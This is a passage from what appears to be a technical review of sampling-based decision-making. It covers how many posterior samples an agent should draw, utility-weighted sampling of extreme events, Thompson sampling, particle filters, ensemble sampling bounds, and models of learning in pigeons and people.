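Vul and colleagues did not fix p, but averaged over all its values. They found that with equal gains and losses, one sample is best whenever acting takes less than ten times as long as sampling. When errors cost nothing, the agent should not think at all if the ratio is low enough. If acting and sampling each take a second, for instance, an agent with 100 seconds can make 100 guesses and expect 50 successes. With one sample per decision it could make only 50 decisions, and would need to get every one right to do as well. Vul and colleagues report that sampling pays only when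 the ratio is at least 2. (The formula for average accuracy puts the switch at 3.)

Under that formula, the best number of samples rises slowly with r. With equal gains and losses, it goes from one to three at r = 9, from three to five at r = 25, and from five to seven at r = 49, so it is roughly the square root of r. At r = 1,000 it is 31. Without a penalty for errors, one sample stays best up to r = 39, and the best number at r = 1,000 is 17. One sample is therefore enough only if samples are fairly slow, but even an agent who can draw a thousand in the time it takes to act should stop after a few dozen.

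A smarter agent would decide when to stop as the samples come in. If an agent plans to draw five samples and the first three agree, the last two cannot change the outcome. Vul and colleagues also analyzed an agent that stops when one answer leads by a set margin, and another that stops when one answer has a set number of votes. When samples are fast, both earn slightly more than an agent that draws a fixed number. But they draw about as many samples on average, and with no penalty for errors, the best average number of samples is still zero or one at ratios below 25.

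How long a mental sample takes is largely a guess. Vul and colleagues consider it reasonable that a trial takes about 10 times as long as a sample, because most experimental trials last a few seconds and considering a hypothesis might take a few hundred milliseconds, but they call this speculation. They also assume that samples are exact, independent draws from the true posterior, and a standard sampling algorithm needs many steps to produce each one. If the mind works in a similar way, its samples may be slow, which favors drawing fewer but also makes it more likely that some other method is better than sampling. Their analysis finds the resource-rational strategy within a set where the only alternative to sampling is guessing.

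The analysis also assumes that each decision needs its own samples, and counts the time taken to draw them. But someone who learns a category and then classifies many objects can use the same sampled rule each time. Drawing more samples should then be worthwhile, because the time spent on sampling is spread over many decisions. Even so, a model with one rule per person fitted the results of the category experiments well.

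### More options and numerical answers

With more than two options, the agent chooses the one with the most votes. Vul and colleagues simulated choices among up to 32 options, assuming that every division of probability among the options was equally likely and that errors carried no penalty. One sample was again best over a wide range of ratios, but as samples became faster, the best number rose more steeply than with two options and reached 75 within the range they tested.

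With N options, the one-sample agent's accuracy is 2/(N+1), compared with 1/N for guessing and an average of (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N)/N for the full posterior. For four options, this gives 0.40 for one sample and 0.52 for the full posterior. For 32 options, it gives 0.06 and 0.13, so one sample is still nearly twice as accurate as guessing but less than half as accurate as the full posterior. Vul and colleagues describe decisions from very few samples as nearly as good as optimal ones. This is fair for two options but too generous for one sample with 32 options. With that many options, the case for stopping early depends mainly on the time it saves.

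For a fixed ratio, the best number of samples grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of options, while accuracy falls. Similarly, when nobody constrains people's speed or accuracy, their response times grow with the logarithm of the number of options (the Hick-Hyman law), and they make more errors. Earlier explanations of the law assumed that people keep accuracy constant, whereas here it follows from maximizing reward per unit of time.

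Some decisions require a number, such as how long to wait for a friend who is late. Suppose the posterior is a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and the agent answers with the average of D samples. The average varies around the posterior mean with variance σ²/D, and the truth itself varies around that mean with variance σ², so the variance of the agent's error is

$$\sigma^2\left(1 + \frac{1}{D}\right)$$

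With one sample, the typical error is about 41% larger than with the full posterior, and with four it is 12% larger. Whether that matters depends on how close an answer has to be to earn a reward. One sample is enough if almost any answer near the posterior will do. If only an extremely precise answer earns anything, even the posterior mean will nearly always fail, so more samples help little. Vul and colleagues found that many samples, up to about 70, are worthwhile only between these extremes and only when samples are fast. If drawing ten or fewer samples doubles the time a decision takes, one sample is best however precise the answer must be.

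### Probability matching and stakes

A one-sample agent chooses each answer with a probability equal to the probability that the answer is right. Psychologists call this probability matching, and knew about it long before anyone proposed posterior sampling. In a typical experiment, people repeatedly predict which of two levers will pay off. If one lever pays 70% of the time and the other pays the remaining 30%, someone who always chooses the first will be right 70% of the time. Many people instead choose it on about 70% of trials, which makes them right only about 58% of the time.

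If people match because they draw one sample, they should come closer to always choosing the better lever when more money is at stake. Vul and colleagues checked this in 25 studies from a review that Nir Vulkan published in 2000. For each study, they converted the observed choices into an effective number of samples. The conversion starts from the exponent L in

$$\frac{P(\text{choose the better option})}{P(\text{choose the other})} = \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{L}$$

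An exponent of L = 1 corresponds to probability matching. For an agent who keeps sampling until one option leads by a set number of votes, L equals that lead. With p = 0.7, such an agent chooses the better option 70% of the time if it stops at a lead of one, and 84% of the time if it waits for a lead of two. Vul and colleagues measured the stakes as the money a person would lose by matching instead of always choosing the better option. On a logarithmic scale, the effective number of samples rose with the stakes (correlation 0.61, 95% confidence interval 0.28 to 0.81).

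The correlation is in the predicted direction, but it is weak evidence that people adjust how many samples they draw. The studies came from different laboratories and differed in many ways besides the stakes. Both measures also depend on p, so part of the correlation may come from how they were calculated. More fundamentally, the time saved by taking one sample instead of several cannot by itself explain why people match in so simple a task. Participants in these experiments have seen how often each lever pays, and someone who has noticed that one pays more often can choose it every time without drawing any samples, which is faster and more accurate than matching. The time saved could explain matching if people use a general-purpose sampling process even when a shortcut exists.

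Vul and colleagues limit their claim to choices people make based on what they believe. When people judge how likely something is, or how similar two things are, they appear to use many samples or the whole posterior. In simple perceptual and motor tasks, performance is often close to the Bayesian ideal.

### Rare outcomes with large payoffs

The majority vote works well partly because every error in these problems is equally bad. A small sample will usually miss a rare outcome, and if that outcome is disastrous, the agent can make a terrible choice. Lieder, Griffiths and Hsu use the example of Russian roulette with a six-shot revolver in *Over-representation of extreme events in decision-making reflects rational use of cognitive resources*. Suppose survival is worth 1, for the thrill, and death is worth minus one billion. An agent who imagines one outcome, drawn according to its probability,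 will imagine surviving and decide to play five times out of six. To refuse at least 99.99% of the time, it would need 51 samples. For a disaster with a probability of one in a million, such as a fatal accident on a single ride without a helmet, it would need almost 700,000 samples to have an even chance of considering the disaster.

Their alternative, utility-weighted sampling, draws extreme outcomes more often than their probability warrants and then partly corrects for this. It is based on importance sampling, a standard method in statistics, in which the agent draws outcomes o₁, …, o_D from some distribution q instead of the true distribution p and gives each a weight to compensate. If Δu(o) is what the agent gains or loses by acting when the outcome is o, its estimate of the expected gain is

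$$\widehat{\Delta U} = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{D} w_i\,\Delta u(o_i)}{\sum_{i=1}^{D} w_i}, \qquad w_i = \frac{p(o_i)}{q(o_i)}$$

With few draws this estimate is biased, meaning that it is wrong on average. Its expected squared error is the squared bias plus the variance. As D grows, the squared bias shrinks in proportion to 1/D², and the variance only in proportion to 1/D, so Lieder and colleagues look for the q that minimizes the variance. It is

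$$q(o) \;\propto\; p(o)\,\big|\Delta u(o) - \mathbb{E}[\Delta u]\big|$$

An outcome should therefore come to mind in proportion to its probability multiplied by how far its utility lies from the average. The agent cannot use this formula as it stands, because the average is what it wants to estimate. It can substitute the average result of similar past decisions, or zero if it has no reason to expect a gain or a loss. With zero, q(o) is proportional to p(o)|Δu(o)|.

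In Russian roulette, a single draw from this distribution is almost certain to be death, so the utility-weighted agent correctly refuses to play. Its estimate of the expected loss is one billion, about six times too large, but it hardly varies from one occasion to the next. An ordinary one-sample agent's estimate is unbiased but swings between a gain of 1 and a loss of one billion.

The variance argument, however, applies only to larger numbers of draws and can fail for very small ones. In one example from Lieder and colleagues, an agent chooses between a sure $1 and a lottery ticket that wins $99 one time in ten and otherwise loses $1. The ticket pays either $98 more than the sure dollar or $2 less, and $8 more on average, so an agent who values money in proportion to its amount should take the ticket. With a single draw, the utility-weighted estimate of this difference is more biased than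 the ordinary one and also more variable, with a standard deviation of 36 compared with 30.

Utility-weighted sampling still leads to much better choices. It draws the win with probability 9.8/(9.8 + 1.8), or 84%, so an agent with one draw takes the ticket 84% of the time. An ordinary one-sample agent takes it 10% of the time. Utility weighting works because, with zero as the reference point, the estimate is positive whenever more draws favor the ticket than oppose it. A draw is more likely than not to favor the ticket exactly when the ticket has the higher expected value. The agent can therefore ignore the weights and follow the majority of draws, as in the two-answer problem. If all errors are equally bad, the utility weights are equal, and the procedure reduces to the majority vote of Vul and colleagues.

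To sample this way, an agent needs extreme outcomes to come to mind easily before it has worked out what they are worth for the present decision. Lieder and colleagues propose that ease of recall is set earlier, when each experience leaves a memory trace whose strength depends on how far its utility was from what the person was used to. One win of $1,000 could then be as easy to recall as a thousand losses of $1.

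If so, people should overestimate how often extreme events happen. Lieder and colleagues asked 100 people online to estimate how many American adults had experienced each of 39 events in 2015, and to rate how extreme each event was. They excluded 22 participants who failed attention checks. Across the 37 events they analyzed, more extreme events tended to have larger relative overestimates (rank correlation 0.46). Participants overestimated murder more than a hundredfold and suicide about tenfold, but underestimated headaches by 4%. They did not overestimate major injury or serious illness, although they also rated these as very extreme.

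The comparison is weak because murder is rare and headaches are very common, and only an estimate for a rare event can be a hundred times too high. Experiments that keep frequency constant avoid this problem. Lieder and colleagues cite such work by Ludvig, Madan and Spetch, in which people recalled extreme outcomes more often than moderate ones that had occurred equally often.

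## How do a few samples replace the posterior when choices come in sequence?

Vul and colleagues worked out how many samples an agent should draw when its decisions do not affect one another. In a bandit problem, however, each choice determines what the agent learns next, so a sampling error can do lasting harm if it steers the agent away from an option it should have tried. The error can also help by leading the agent to try options that a more precise agent would neglect.

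The outcome depends on where in the decision process the agent samples. It can draw a new sample at every choice, or draw one and act on it for a whole episode. It can also represent its entire belief with a small set of samples, or keep the full posterior and sample only the futures it considers when planning.

### A fresh draw at every choice

William Thompson proposed the oldest of these algorithms in 1933, for clinical trials that compare two treatments. According to Russo, Van Roy and colleagues (2017), in *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling*, researchers then largely ignored it for decades, although several rediscovered it independently. For options that succeed or fail, Thompson sampling has three steps:

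1. For each option, draw one success rate from the current Beta distribution.
2. Choose the option with the highest draw.
3. Observe the outcome, add one to that option's count of successes or failures, and return to step 1.

The agent draws a plausible success rate rather than a simulated success or failure, so it chooses each option with the posterior probability that the option is best. This is the probability matching described in the previous section, applied to a belief that changes with every outcome.

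In an example from Russo and colleagues, an agent has tried two options a thousand times each, with 600 and 400 successes, and a third option five times, with two successes. Thompson sampling chooses the three options with probabilities of about 0.82, 0 and 0.18. The second and third have similar posterior means, but only the third could plausibly be better than the first. An epsilon-greedy agent would divide its random choices equally among the options and so waste trials on the second.

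An agent that always takes the option with the highest posterior mean can get stuck on a worse one, as in the clinical trials that Villar and colleagues simulated. Russo and colleagues simulated three options with success rates of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, starting from uniform priors. If the worst option succeeds on its first two trials, its mean rises to 0.75 and later settles near 0.7, while the means of the untried options stay at 0.5. Thompson sampling escapes because a draw for an untried option will often be higher than the draw for the worst one.

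### More draws, less exploration

Thompson sampling is the few-sample agent when the number of draws, D, is 1. With more draws, the agent averages D sampled success rates for each option and takes the option with the highest average. A larger D brings the agent closer to the best choice in a single decision, but in a sequence it also reduces exploration.

In the earlier problem, option A succeeds at a known rate of 0.6 and option B's rate has a uniform prior. The agent tries B if the average of its D draws exceeds 0.6. With one draw, the probability of trying B is 1 − 0.6 = 0.40. With two, the sum of the draws must exceed 1.2, which has probability 0.8²/2 = 0.32. The probabilities for larger D follow from the distribution of a sum of uniform variables.

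| Draws averaged (D) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of trying B | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.14 | 0.00025 |

As D grows, the average approaches B's posterior mean of 0.5, and the agent almost never tries B. With D = 100, it would try B about once in 4,000 choices. An agent that uses the full posterior only to compute means never tries B, so it never learns whether B is better.

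Sampling error therefore produces exploration, but the agent does not calculate what the exploration is worth. The exact planner tries B if four or more choices remain and takes A otherwise. The one-sample agent tries B with probability 0.40 however many choices remain, even on the last one, when information has no further use. This probability does respond to evidence, rising to 0.64 after one success on B and falling to 0.16 after one failure.

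Over five choices, the one-sample agent's expected total is 2.933 successes, compared with 3.000 for always taking A and 3.087 for the exact planner. Exploration improves its later choices. By the fifth, its expected reward has risen to 0.608, slightly more than A provides, and by about the ninth its running total is ahead of the total from always taking A. In the long run its expected reward per choice approaches 0.68, the average success rate of whichever option is better, while an agent that always takes A stays at 0.60. So even if drawing takes no time, very many draws are better than one for a handful of choices, but one is better for a long series.

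### One draw for a whole episode

Many sequential problems involve more than a choice among fixed options. In a Markov decision process, each action can also move the agent to a new state, as when a driver's turn determines which roads come next. Strens (2000), in *A Bayesian Framework for Reinforcement Learning*, proposed drawing one hypothesis about the whole environment and acting on it for some time:

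1. Draw a complete hypothesis from the posterior, including the probability of each transition and the reward for each action.
2. Compute the best policy for that hypothesis.
3. Follow the policy for the whole episode and record what happens.
4. Update the posterior and draw a new hypothesis for the next episode.

Earlier work had resampled as often as possible. Strens argued that keeping a hypothesis makes exploration consistent, and compared this with how people test an idea through a coherent course of action before forming a new one. Keeping a hypothesis also saves computation, because the agent solves for a policy only once per episode.

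Keeping the same sample from one choice to the next matters when information lies several steps away. Suppose a driver can find out whether an unfamiliar road is faster only by taking five turns in a row, and each new sample favors continuing with probability 0.4. A driver who draws a new sample at every turn completes the route with probability 0.4⁵, or about 1%, compared with 40% for a driver who keeps the first sample.

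In a simple bandit problem there is no such benefit, because a single choice already provides information. An agent that draws B's success rate once and holds it for five choices keeps choosing B even after B has failed several times. It expects 5 × (0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.6) = 2.80 successes, compared with 2.93 for an agent that makes a fresh draw before each choice.

Osband, Van Roy and Russo (2013), in *(More) Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Posterior Sampling*, gave the episodic method a performance guarantee. For S states, A actions, episodes of length τ and T steps in total, its expected regret is at most of order

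$$\tau S\sqrt{A\,T\log(SAT)}$$

where regret is the expected reward lost by not acting optimally throughout. The average is over environments drawn from the agent's prior. Since the bound grows roughly with the square root of T, the loss per step shrinks toward zero.

The proof starts from the fact that, given everything observed so far, the sampled environment and the true one have the same distribution. On average, therefore, the reward the agent expects in its sampled environment equals the reward an optimal agent would get in the true one. Average regret is then the difference between the reward the chosen policy is expected to earn in the sampled environment and the reward it earns in the true one. This gap closes as the agent gains experience, because later samples resemble the true environment more closely.

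Osband and colleagues contrast their method with BOSS, an algorithm that draws many environments and combines them into one optimistic environment, so that drawing more samples increases exploration. In the bandit example, an agent that used the highest of D draws for B, instead of their average, would try B with probability 1 − 0.6^D, which is 0.40, 0.64 and 0.78 for one, two and three draws. How much an agent explores therefore depends on how it combines its draws as well as how many it takes.

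### When the samples are the belief

Thompson sampling and its episodic version draw from an up-to-date posterior, so the agent still has to maintain one. This is easy when two counts per option are enough, but in many problems no such summary exists. A particle filter instead represents the belief by D hypotheses, called particles:

1. Draw D particles from the prior and give each a weight of 1/D.
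2. After each observation, multiply each particle's weight by the probability of the observation under that particle, and rescale the weights to sum to one.
3. Resample: draw D new particles from the current set, with replacement and with probabilities equal to the weights, then reset the weights to 1/D.
4. Choose an action using the particles, for instance by averaging them or by picking one at random, and return to step 2.

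Resampling stops the agent from using its limited memory on hypotheses that the data have almost ruled out. But it only copies existing particles, so the number of distinct particles can never increase. Even if the observations are uninformative and all weights stay equal, random copying eliminates particles. On average, one round reduces ten distinct particles to about 6.5, and a set of D particles becomes D copies of one original after a little under 2D rounds. Informative observations usually speed up this loss.

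A small set can also lose the hypotheses that matter for the decision. Suppose four particles, with success rates of 0.2, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9, represent an agent's belief about B. The agent tries B once and it fails. The weights become proportional to 0.8, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, which leaves 22% of the weight on the two particles that favor B over A. Four resampling draws miss both with probability 0.778⁴, or 37%. If that happens, the agent never tries B again, because choosing A reveals nothing about B and resampling cannot restore the lost particles. Thompson sampling from the exact posterior would still try B 16% of the time after the same failure.

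With one particle (D = 1), a plain particle filter does not learn, because that particle always has a weight of one, whatever the agent observes. Thompson sampling also acts on one sample, but it draws that sample from a belief based on all the evidence. We therefore have to distinguish an agent that acts on one sample from an agent that remembers only one.

The agent can slow the collapse in several standard ways. It can resample only when the weights have become very uneven, or move each copy by a small random amount after resampling. It can also occasionally replace particles with new draws based on past observations, but then it has to remember those observations or a summary of them.

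### Sampling the future

The exact planner considers every sequence of outcomes that could follow a choice. A Monte Carlo planner estimates the same quantity from a sample of them:

1. For an option under consideration, draw a success rate from the posterior and simulate an outcome.
2. Update the beliefs as if the outcome had really occurred, select the next option, and simulate again until no choices remain.
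3. Repeat this D times for each option and average the total rewards.
4. Take the option with the highest average.

Here D is the number of imagined futures, and increasing it has a different effect. The simulated agent learns from its simulated outcomes, so the average over these futures includes the value of information. With enough futures, the planner explores exactly when exploring is worthwhile.

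With four choices left, trying B first is worth 2.433 and taking A throughout is worth 2.400. Suppose the planner already knows the best later choices and values each choice of A at 0.6. If it simulates one future that starts with B, the total exceeds 2.4 only when B succeeds twice in a row, so the planner tries B one third of the time. With 100 simulated futures it tries B about 65% of the time, and with 1,000 about 89%. By contrast, an agent that averages success rates stops trying B as D grows.

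The numbers are large because the difference between the options is only 0.033, while the total reward in a single simulated future has a standard deviation of 0.85. Real planners face a harder problem because they do not know the best later choices and have to estimate them by further sampling. If a planner samples five outcomes for each of two options at every step, looking four choices ahead produces 10⁴ = 10,000 simulated sequences. *Bayesian Sparse Sampling for On-line Reward Optimization* describes one attempt to reduce this computation by combining sampled look-ahead with information from the posterior.

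A planner with a small budget also has to decide how to divide it. *Heuristics and optimal solutions to the breadth–depth dilemma* (Moreno-Bote, Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues, 2020) studies an agent that can observe C outcomes. The agent must allocate all its observations among the options before seeing any result, and then it picks the option with the highest posterior mean. If the success rates have a uniform prior and the agent divides its observations evenly among the options it samples, then with a budget of up to five it does best to use each observation on a different option. With a large budget, it does best to sample about √C options, with √C observations each.

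We can see why from the case of one observation per option. An option that succeeds has a posterior mean of 2/3, and one that fails has a mean of 1/3. With M options, the expected success rate of the final choice is

$$\frac{2}{3} - \frac{1}{3}\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{M}$$

With four observations, observing four options once each gives 0.646, compared with 0.611 for two options observed twice each and 0.5 for a single option. But one observation per option can never give more than 2/3, however many options the agent samples. With 100 observations, observing ten options ten times each gives 0.87, compared with 0.67 for a hundred options and 0.66 for two.

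According to Moreno-Bote and colleagues, breadth stops being best at a budget of three observations if most options are good and around ten if most are poor. Allowing unequal allocations improves rewards by at most about 5% under the uniform prior. If the agent gets feedback between rounds, it should start broadly and then concentrate on the most promising options.

The samples in this study are real observations, which give the agent new information, whereas a draw from the posterior only reveals what the agent already believes. The result therefore applies to a few-sample agent only if sampling is its only way to find out what its beliefs imply, for example because it must recall or imagine each outcome.

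The preference for breadth also weakens when the options form a sequence. *Deep imagination is a close to optimal policy for planning* (Moreno-Bote and Mastrogiuseppe, 2021) analyzes decision trees in which each choice opens up further choices, such as choosing a country, then a city, then a restaurant. In most conditions, the best policy was to examine only two actions at each point and use the rest of the budget to look further ahead. Breadth was better only for small budgets in poor environments, and often only slightly.

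### What one draw per choice loses in the long run

Theorists usually judge bandit algorithms by how regret grows with the number of choices T. If regret grows more slowly than T, the average loss per choice approaches zero. An agent that always takes A has linear regret, because it loses an average of 0.08 per choice however long it plays.

Agrawal and Goyal (2012), in *Further Optimal Regret Bounds for Thompson Sampling*, showed that Thompson sampling avoids this. For fixed success rates, with μ* the highest, its expected regret is at most

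$$(1+\epsilon)\sum_{i}\frac{\mu^*-\mu_i}{\mathrm{KL}(\mu_i,\mu^*)}\,\ln T \;+\; O\!\left(\frac{K}{\epsilon^2}\right)$$

where the sum runs over the inferior options, ε is any small positive number, and KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between an inferior option's outcomes and the best option's. The first term matches a lower bound that Lai and Robbins proved for bandit algorithms in general, so no algorithm can improve on it substantially in the long run.

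For two treatments with success rates of 0.5 and 0.3, the factor in front of ln T is about 2.4, so each tenfold increase in patients adds only about 5.6 lost successes. An epsilon-greedy rule with ε = 0.1 gives the worse treatment to at least 5% of patients, so it loses at least 10 successes among 1,000 patients and 100 among 10,000.

The logarithmic bound can be large when two options are almost equally good, because the agent takes a long time to distinguish them. Agrawal and Goyal also proved a bound of order √(KT ln T) that holds for any success rates. In addition, Bubeck and Liu (2013), in *Prior-free and prior-dependent regret bounds for Thompson Sampling*, showed that for any prior, if the agent's prior is correct, average regret is at most

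$$14\sqrt{KT}$$

and that for some priors every algorithm has a regret of at least √(KT)/20.

These guarantees apply to a single draw per choice, so an agent does not need a large D to learn well in the long run. But they are weak for short problems. Regret cannot exceed T if the reward for each choice is at most 1, and the bound of Bubeck and Liu falls below T only when T is greater than 196K, which means more than 588 choices with three options. The bound is therefore uninformative for someone who takes ten flights with three airlines, and the exact calculation for five choices above showed that exploring by sampling can yield less reward than not exploring at all.

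### Small errors that never average out

The guarantees also assume that each draw comes from the exact posterior. *Thompson Sampling with Approximate Inference* (Phan, Abbasi-Yadkori and Domke, 2019) shows that drawing from an approximation can make regret grow linearly, even if the approximation's error stays below an arbitrarily small constant at every step. The paper measures this error by the α-divergence, a family of measures that includes the Kullback-Leibler divergence in both directions.

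Some of these approximations explore too much because they keep moving a little probability to hypotheses that favor the worse option, even as evidence accumulates. The agent then chooses the worse option with at least some fixed probability at every step.

Other approximations explore too little, which prevents the agent from correcting its error. An agent whose belief about B is correct except that it leaves out every success rate above 0.6 will always take A. Taking A reveals nothing about B, so neither the true posterior nor the error changes. The Kullback-Leibler divergence of this approximation from the posterior stays at ln(1/0.6), or 0.51. If the prior had given B only a 1% chance of being better than A, the same omission would produce a divergence of just 0.01, and the agent would still never correct it.

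Phan and colleagues stress that these are worst cases and that an approximate method can still perform well. But a bound on one such divergence does not guarantee good performance. *Bayesian Bandit Algorithms with Approximate Inference in Stochastic Linear Bandits* (2024) makes the same point for problems in which options share features.

Forced exploration can fix the failure caused by too little exploration, but it does not help an agent that already explores too much. For certain divergences, regret becomes sublinear if the agent picks an option at random with a probability that falls toward zero, but slowly enough that it never stops trying any option. One such schedule is a probability of 1/t at choice t, which produces only about seven random choices in the first thousand.

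One simulation by Phan and colleagues can be read as a test of D, the number of posterior draws an agent averages. The better of two options gave an average reward of 0.6 and the other 0.5, but the agent started with a misleading prior that favored the worse one. The simulation compared exact Thompson sampling, which uses a single draw, with an agent whose draws had the correct mean but only 0.09 times the correct variance. Averaging D draws from a normal posterior divides the variance by D, so this agent behaves like one that averages about 11 draws. Over 100 choices it had more regret than exact Thompson sampling because it mostly stayed with the worse option. An agent whose draws varied too widely also did worse than exact Thompson sampling.

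The argument for using few samples in one-off decisions does not automatically apply to sequences. It assumes that an error affects only one decision and that the next decision starts from a correct posterior. In a bandit problem, an error also changes which observations the agent gets, and a missing observation can preserve the belief that caused the error. The argument also assumes that acting on the full posterior is ideal and that sampling error only makes decisions worse. In a sequence, an agent that uses the full posterior but ignores the value of information is not ideal, and sampling error can improve its choices.

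Repeated choices can also make relying on one sample less harmful than in unrelated decisions. When the better answer has a probability of 0.7, a one-sample agent loses 12 percentage points of accuracy on every new question. If it keeps choosing between the same two options, its posterior narrows and its draws increasingly agree with the posterior mean, so the loss per choice shrinks. This requires the agent to keep learning about both options and to draw from the updated posterior.

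### How many models does an ensemble need?

Ensemble sampling is an algorithm in which the agent keeps a fixed number of hypotheses for the whole run. Lu and Van Roy (2017), in *Ensemble Sampling*, designed it for models such as neural networks, whose exact posterior is too hard to compute. Like a particle filter, it represents the belief by D models, but it does not resample them:

1. Draw D models from the prior.
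2. At each choice, pick one model at random and take the action that is best under it.
3. Observe the reward and update every model, adding separate random noise to the reward for each one.

The added noise prevents the models from becoming identical. Suppose an option's mean reward has a standard normal prior, and each observed reward varies around that mean with a variance of one. Model j starts from a prior draw z_j. After n rewards r_i with added noise w_ij, its estimate is

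$$\frac{z_j + \sum_{i=1}^{n}(r_i + w_{ij})}{n+1}$$

All models see the same rewards, so they differ only through z_j and the added noise. Together these give each model a variance of (n+1)/(n+1)² = 1/(n+1), which is the posterior variance. If the actions are fixed in advance, the models are independent draws from the posterior. But in ensemble sampling the models also determine the actions, which can distort the set of models.

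A small ensemble can fail from the start. In the example with options A and B, the agent never tries B if all D models begin with a success rate for B below 0.6. The probability of this is 0.6^D, which is 60% for one model, 8% for five and 0.6% for ten. Thompson sampling avoids the problem because it draws a new model at each choice. Lu and Van Roy point out that, in a sense, it uses T models over T choices.

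Most theory on ensemble size concerns linear bandits, in which an option's expected reward is a weighted sum of F features and the agent must learn the weights. Lu and Van Roy stated that regret would exceed that of Thompson sampling by at most a small fixed amount per choice if D grew with the logarithm of T. Qin, Wen and colleagues (2022), in *An Analysis of Ensemble Sampling*, found a mistake in the proof. It compared the ensemble's actions with those Thompson sampling would take given the ensemble's history. But Thompson sampling would have made different earlier choices and, because the data depend on past choices, would have a different history. Qin and colleagues add that the mistake carries over to an application of ensemble sampling in the paper by Phan and colleagues.

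Qin and colleagues then proved a correct bound, but it needs about KT/F models to match Thompson sampling. When there are as many options as features, that means one model per choice. *Ensemble sampling for linear bandits* (Janz, Litvak and Szepesvári, 2023) noted that needing so many models defeats the purpose of the method, and proved that about F log T models are enough for regret to grow roughly with √T. Its regret bound was larger than Thompson sampling's by a factor of F. *Sharp analysis of linear ensemble sampling* (Janz, Akhavan and Szepesvári, 2026) removed this factor.

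The latest result, in *Linear Ensemble Sampling with Smaller Ensembles* (Hwang and Oh, 2026), reduces the number of models further. The agent keeps all past observations but redraws the random differences between its models whenever the accumulated data have changed substantially. This is a compromise between a fixed set of models and a fresh draw at every choice.

| Analysis | Models sufficient for the bound | Regret bound, ignoring logarithms |
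|---|---|---|
| Qin and colleagues | KT/F | √(FT), averaged over the prior |
| Janz and colleagues (2023) | F log T | F^(5/2) √T |
| Janz and colleagues (2026) | F log T | F^(3/2) √T |
| Hwang and Oh | F log F + F log log T | F^(3/2) √T |

The numbers of models in the table leave out constant factors. With ten features and a million choices, F log T is about 138 and the expression from Hwang and Oh is about 49. Including the constants from the proofs makes these numbers much larger. The 2026 theorem by Janz and colleagues requires at least 2,000 F log(T/δ) models for a guarantee that holds with probability 1 − 4δ. For two features, 1,000 choices and a probability of 96%, that is about 46,000 models. Far fewer can work in practice. Lu and Van Roy got good results from a few models in simulations with neural networks, and Hwang and Oh found that their smaller ensembles performed about as well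 as existing methods.

Janz and colleagues also proved a lower limit on the number of models the agent needs. With F/2 models or fewer, there are problems in which it has at least an even chance of losing, on average, a quarter of the best possible reward per choice, no matter how long it continues. In their example, an action can point in any direction in a space with F dimensions. The agent's actions are always combinations of the D directions in which its models started, so it never explores at least half of the dimensions. The number of hypotheses that an agent must carry from one choice to the next therefore grows with the complexity of the problem, even though one fresh draw per choice is enough if the agent can sample from the exact posterior.

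## Do people who learn step by step behave like few-sample agents?

The evidence differs from task to task. Adults guessing a hidden cause tend to keep one hypothesis until the evidence goes against it, as an agent with a single sample would. People tracking a changing source of data look more like agents with a hundred samples. In bandit problems, people choose more randomly when they are more uncertain, which fits Thompson sampling, but many also seek out uncertain or novel options for their own sake. Few of these experiments estimated D, the number of samples, for each person, and most compared only a few models.

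### Sudden learning in individual pigeons

In a conditioning experiment, an animal repeatedly receives food after a signal and comes to respond to the signal itself. Averaged over many pigeons, pecking at the signal rises smoothly, much as an ideal Bayesian learner's expectation of food would. But in 2004, Gallistel, Fairhurst and Balsam showed that an individual bird typically starts pecking abruptly, often within a single trial, and that its rate of pecking keeps fluctuating afterwards. The average looks smooth because different birds start at different times.

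*The pigeon as particle filter* (Daw and Courville, 2008) reproduced this pattern with a one-particle filter. Each simulated bird holds a single number w, its estimate of how much food the signal predicts, and treats it as certain. After each trial it draws a new w from the posterior implied by its old w and the latest outcome. This filter learns because each new draw takes the outcome into account, unlike the plain one-particle filter of the previous section, which can only copy its particle and so never learns.

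The simulated birds also assume that the true value usually drifts slowly but has a 7.5% chance of jumping on each trial. We calculate from the simulation's settings that a bird with w = 0 that receives a reward of 1 infers a jump with a probability of about 14%. If it does, it draws a new w from a distribution centered on 0.8. Otherwise w moves, on average, only 4% of the way toward the reward. A bird that has reached w = 1 still infers a jump on about 2% of rewarded trials, so its behavior never quite settles. In simulations without jumps, individual birds learned gradually. The abruptness therefore depends on both the assumption about jumps and the single sample.

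In the same model, a group can look more sophisticated than any of its members. In a design called backward blocking, signals A and B together precede a reward, and later B alone precedes it. People then expect less from A, as if they had reasoned that B was responsible all along. An exact Bayesian learner does this by tracking the constraint that the values of A and B must add up to the reward. A simulated individual holds only one pair of values, but the group's average for A still falls, because individuals who had credited A are surprised when B alone brings the reward, and so are more likely to infer a jump and draw new values. Daw and Courville note that this can be tested, since the people who gave B the least credit at first should later show the largest drop for A.

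These simulations show that one sample can be enough to produce the pattern, but not that one is the best-fitting number, because Daw and Courville chose it in advance to make their point in the most extreme way. They compared simulated and real learning curves without fitting other values of D, and they thought relying only on so few particles was too brittle to be realistic.

With few particles, the order of the evidence can also matter, because a hypothesis eliminated early may be unavailable when later observations favor it. Exact Bayesian updating gives the same answer regardless of their order when the observations are independent given the hypothesis. Abbott and Griffiths (2011), in *Exploring the Influence of Particle Filter Parameters on Order Effects*, studied how a particle filter's settings affect order effects in causal learning.

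### Keeping a hypothesis until it fails

Bonawitz, Denison and colleagues (2014), in *Win-Stay, Lose-Sample*, proposed a rule for a learner who holds one hypothesis at a time:

1. Draw a hypothesis h from the prior.
2. After each observation d, keep h with probability p(d|h), the probability of the observation under that hypothesis.
3. Otherwise, draw a new hypothesis from the posterior given all the evidence so far. This may turn out to be the same one again.

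A group of such learners reproduces the posterior. Suppose that before observation d, the share of learners who hold each hypothesis equals its current probability P(h), and let Z be the sum of P(h)p(d|h) over all hypotheses. Then a share P(h)p(d|h) of the group holds h and keeps it. By Bayes' rule this equals Z·P(h|d). A share 1−Z of the group gives up its hypothesis, and these learners adopt h with probability P(h|d). The total share holding h is therefore

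$$Z\,P(h\mid d) + (1-Z)\,P(h\mid d) = P(h\mid d)$$

The argument still holds if we multiply all the probabilities of keeping a hypothesis by the same constant, provided none exceeds one. The version that needs the least computation uses the largest such constant, so a learner always keeps its hypothesis if that hypothesis predicted the observation best.

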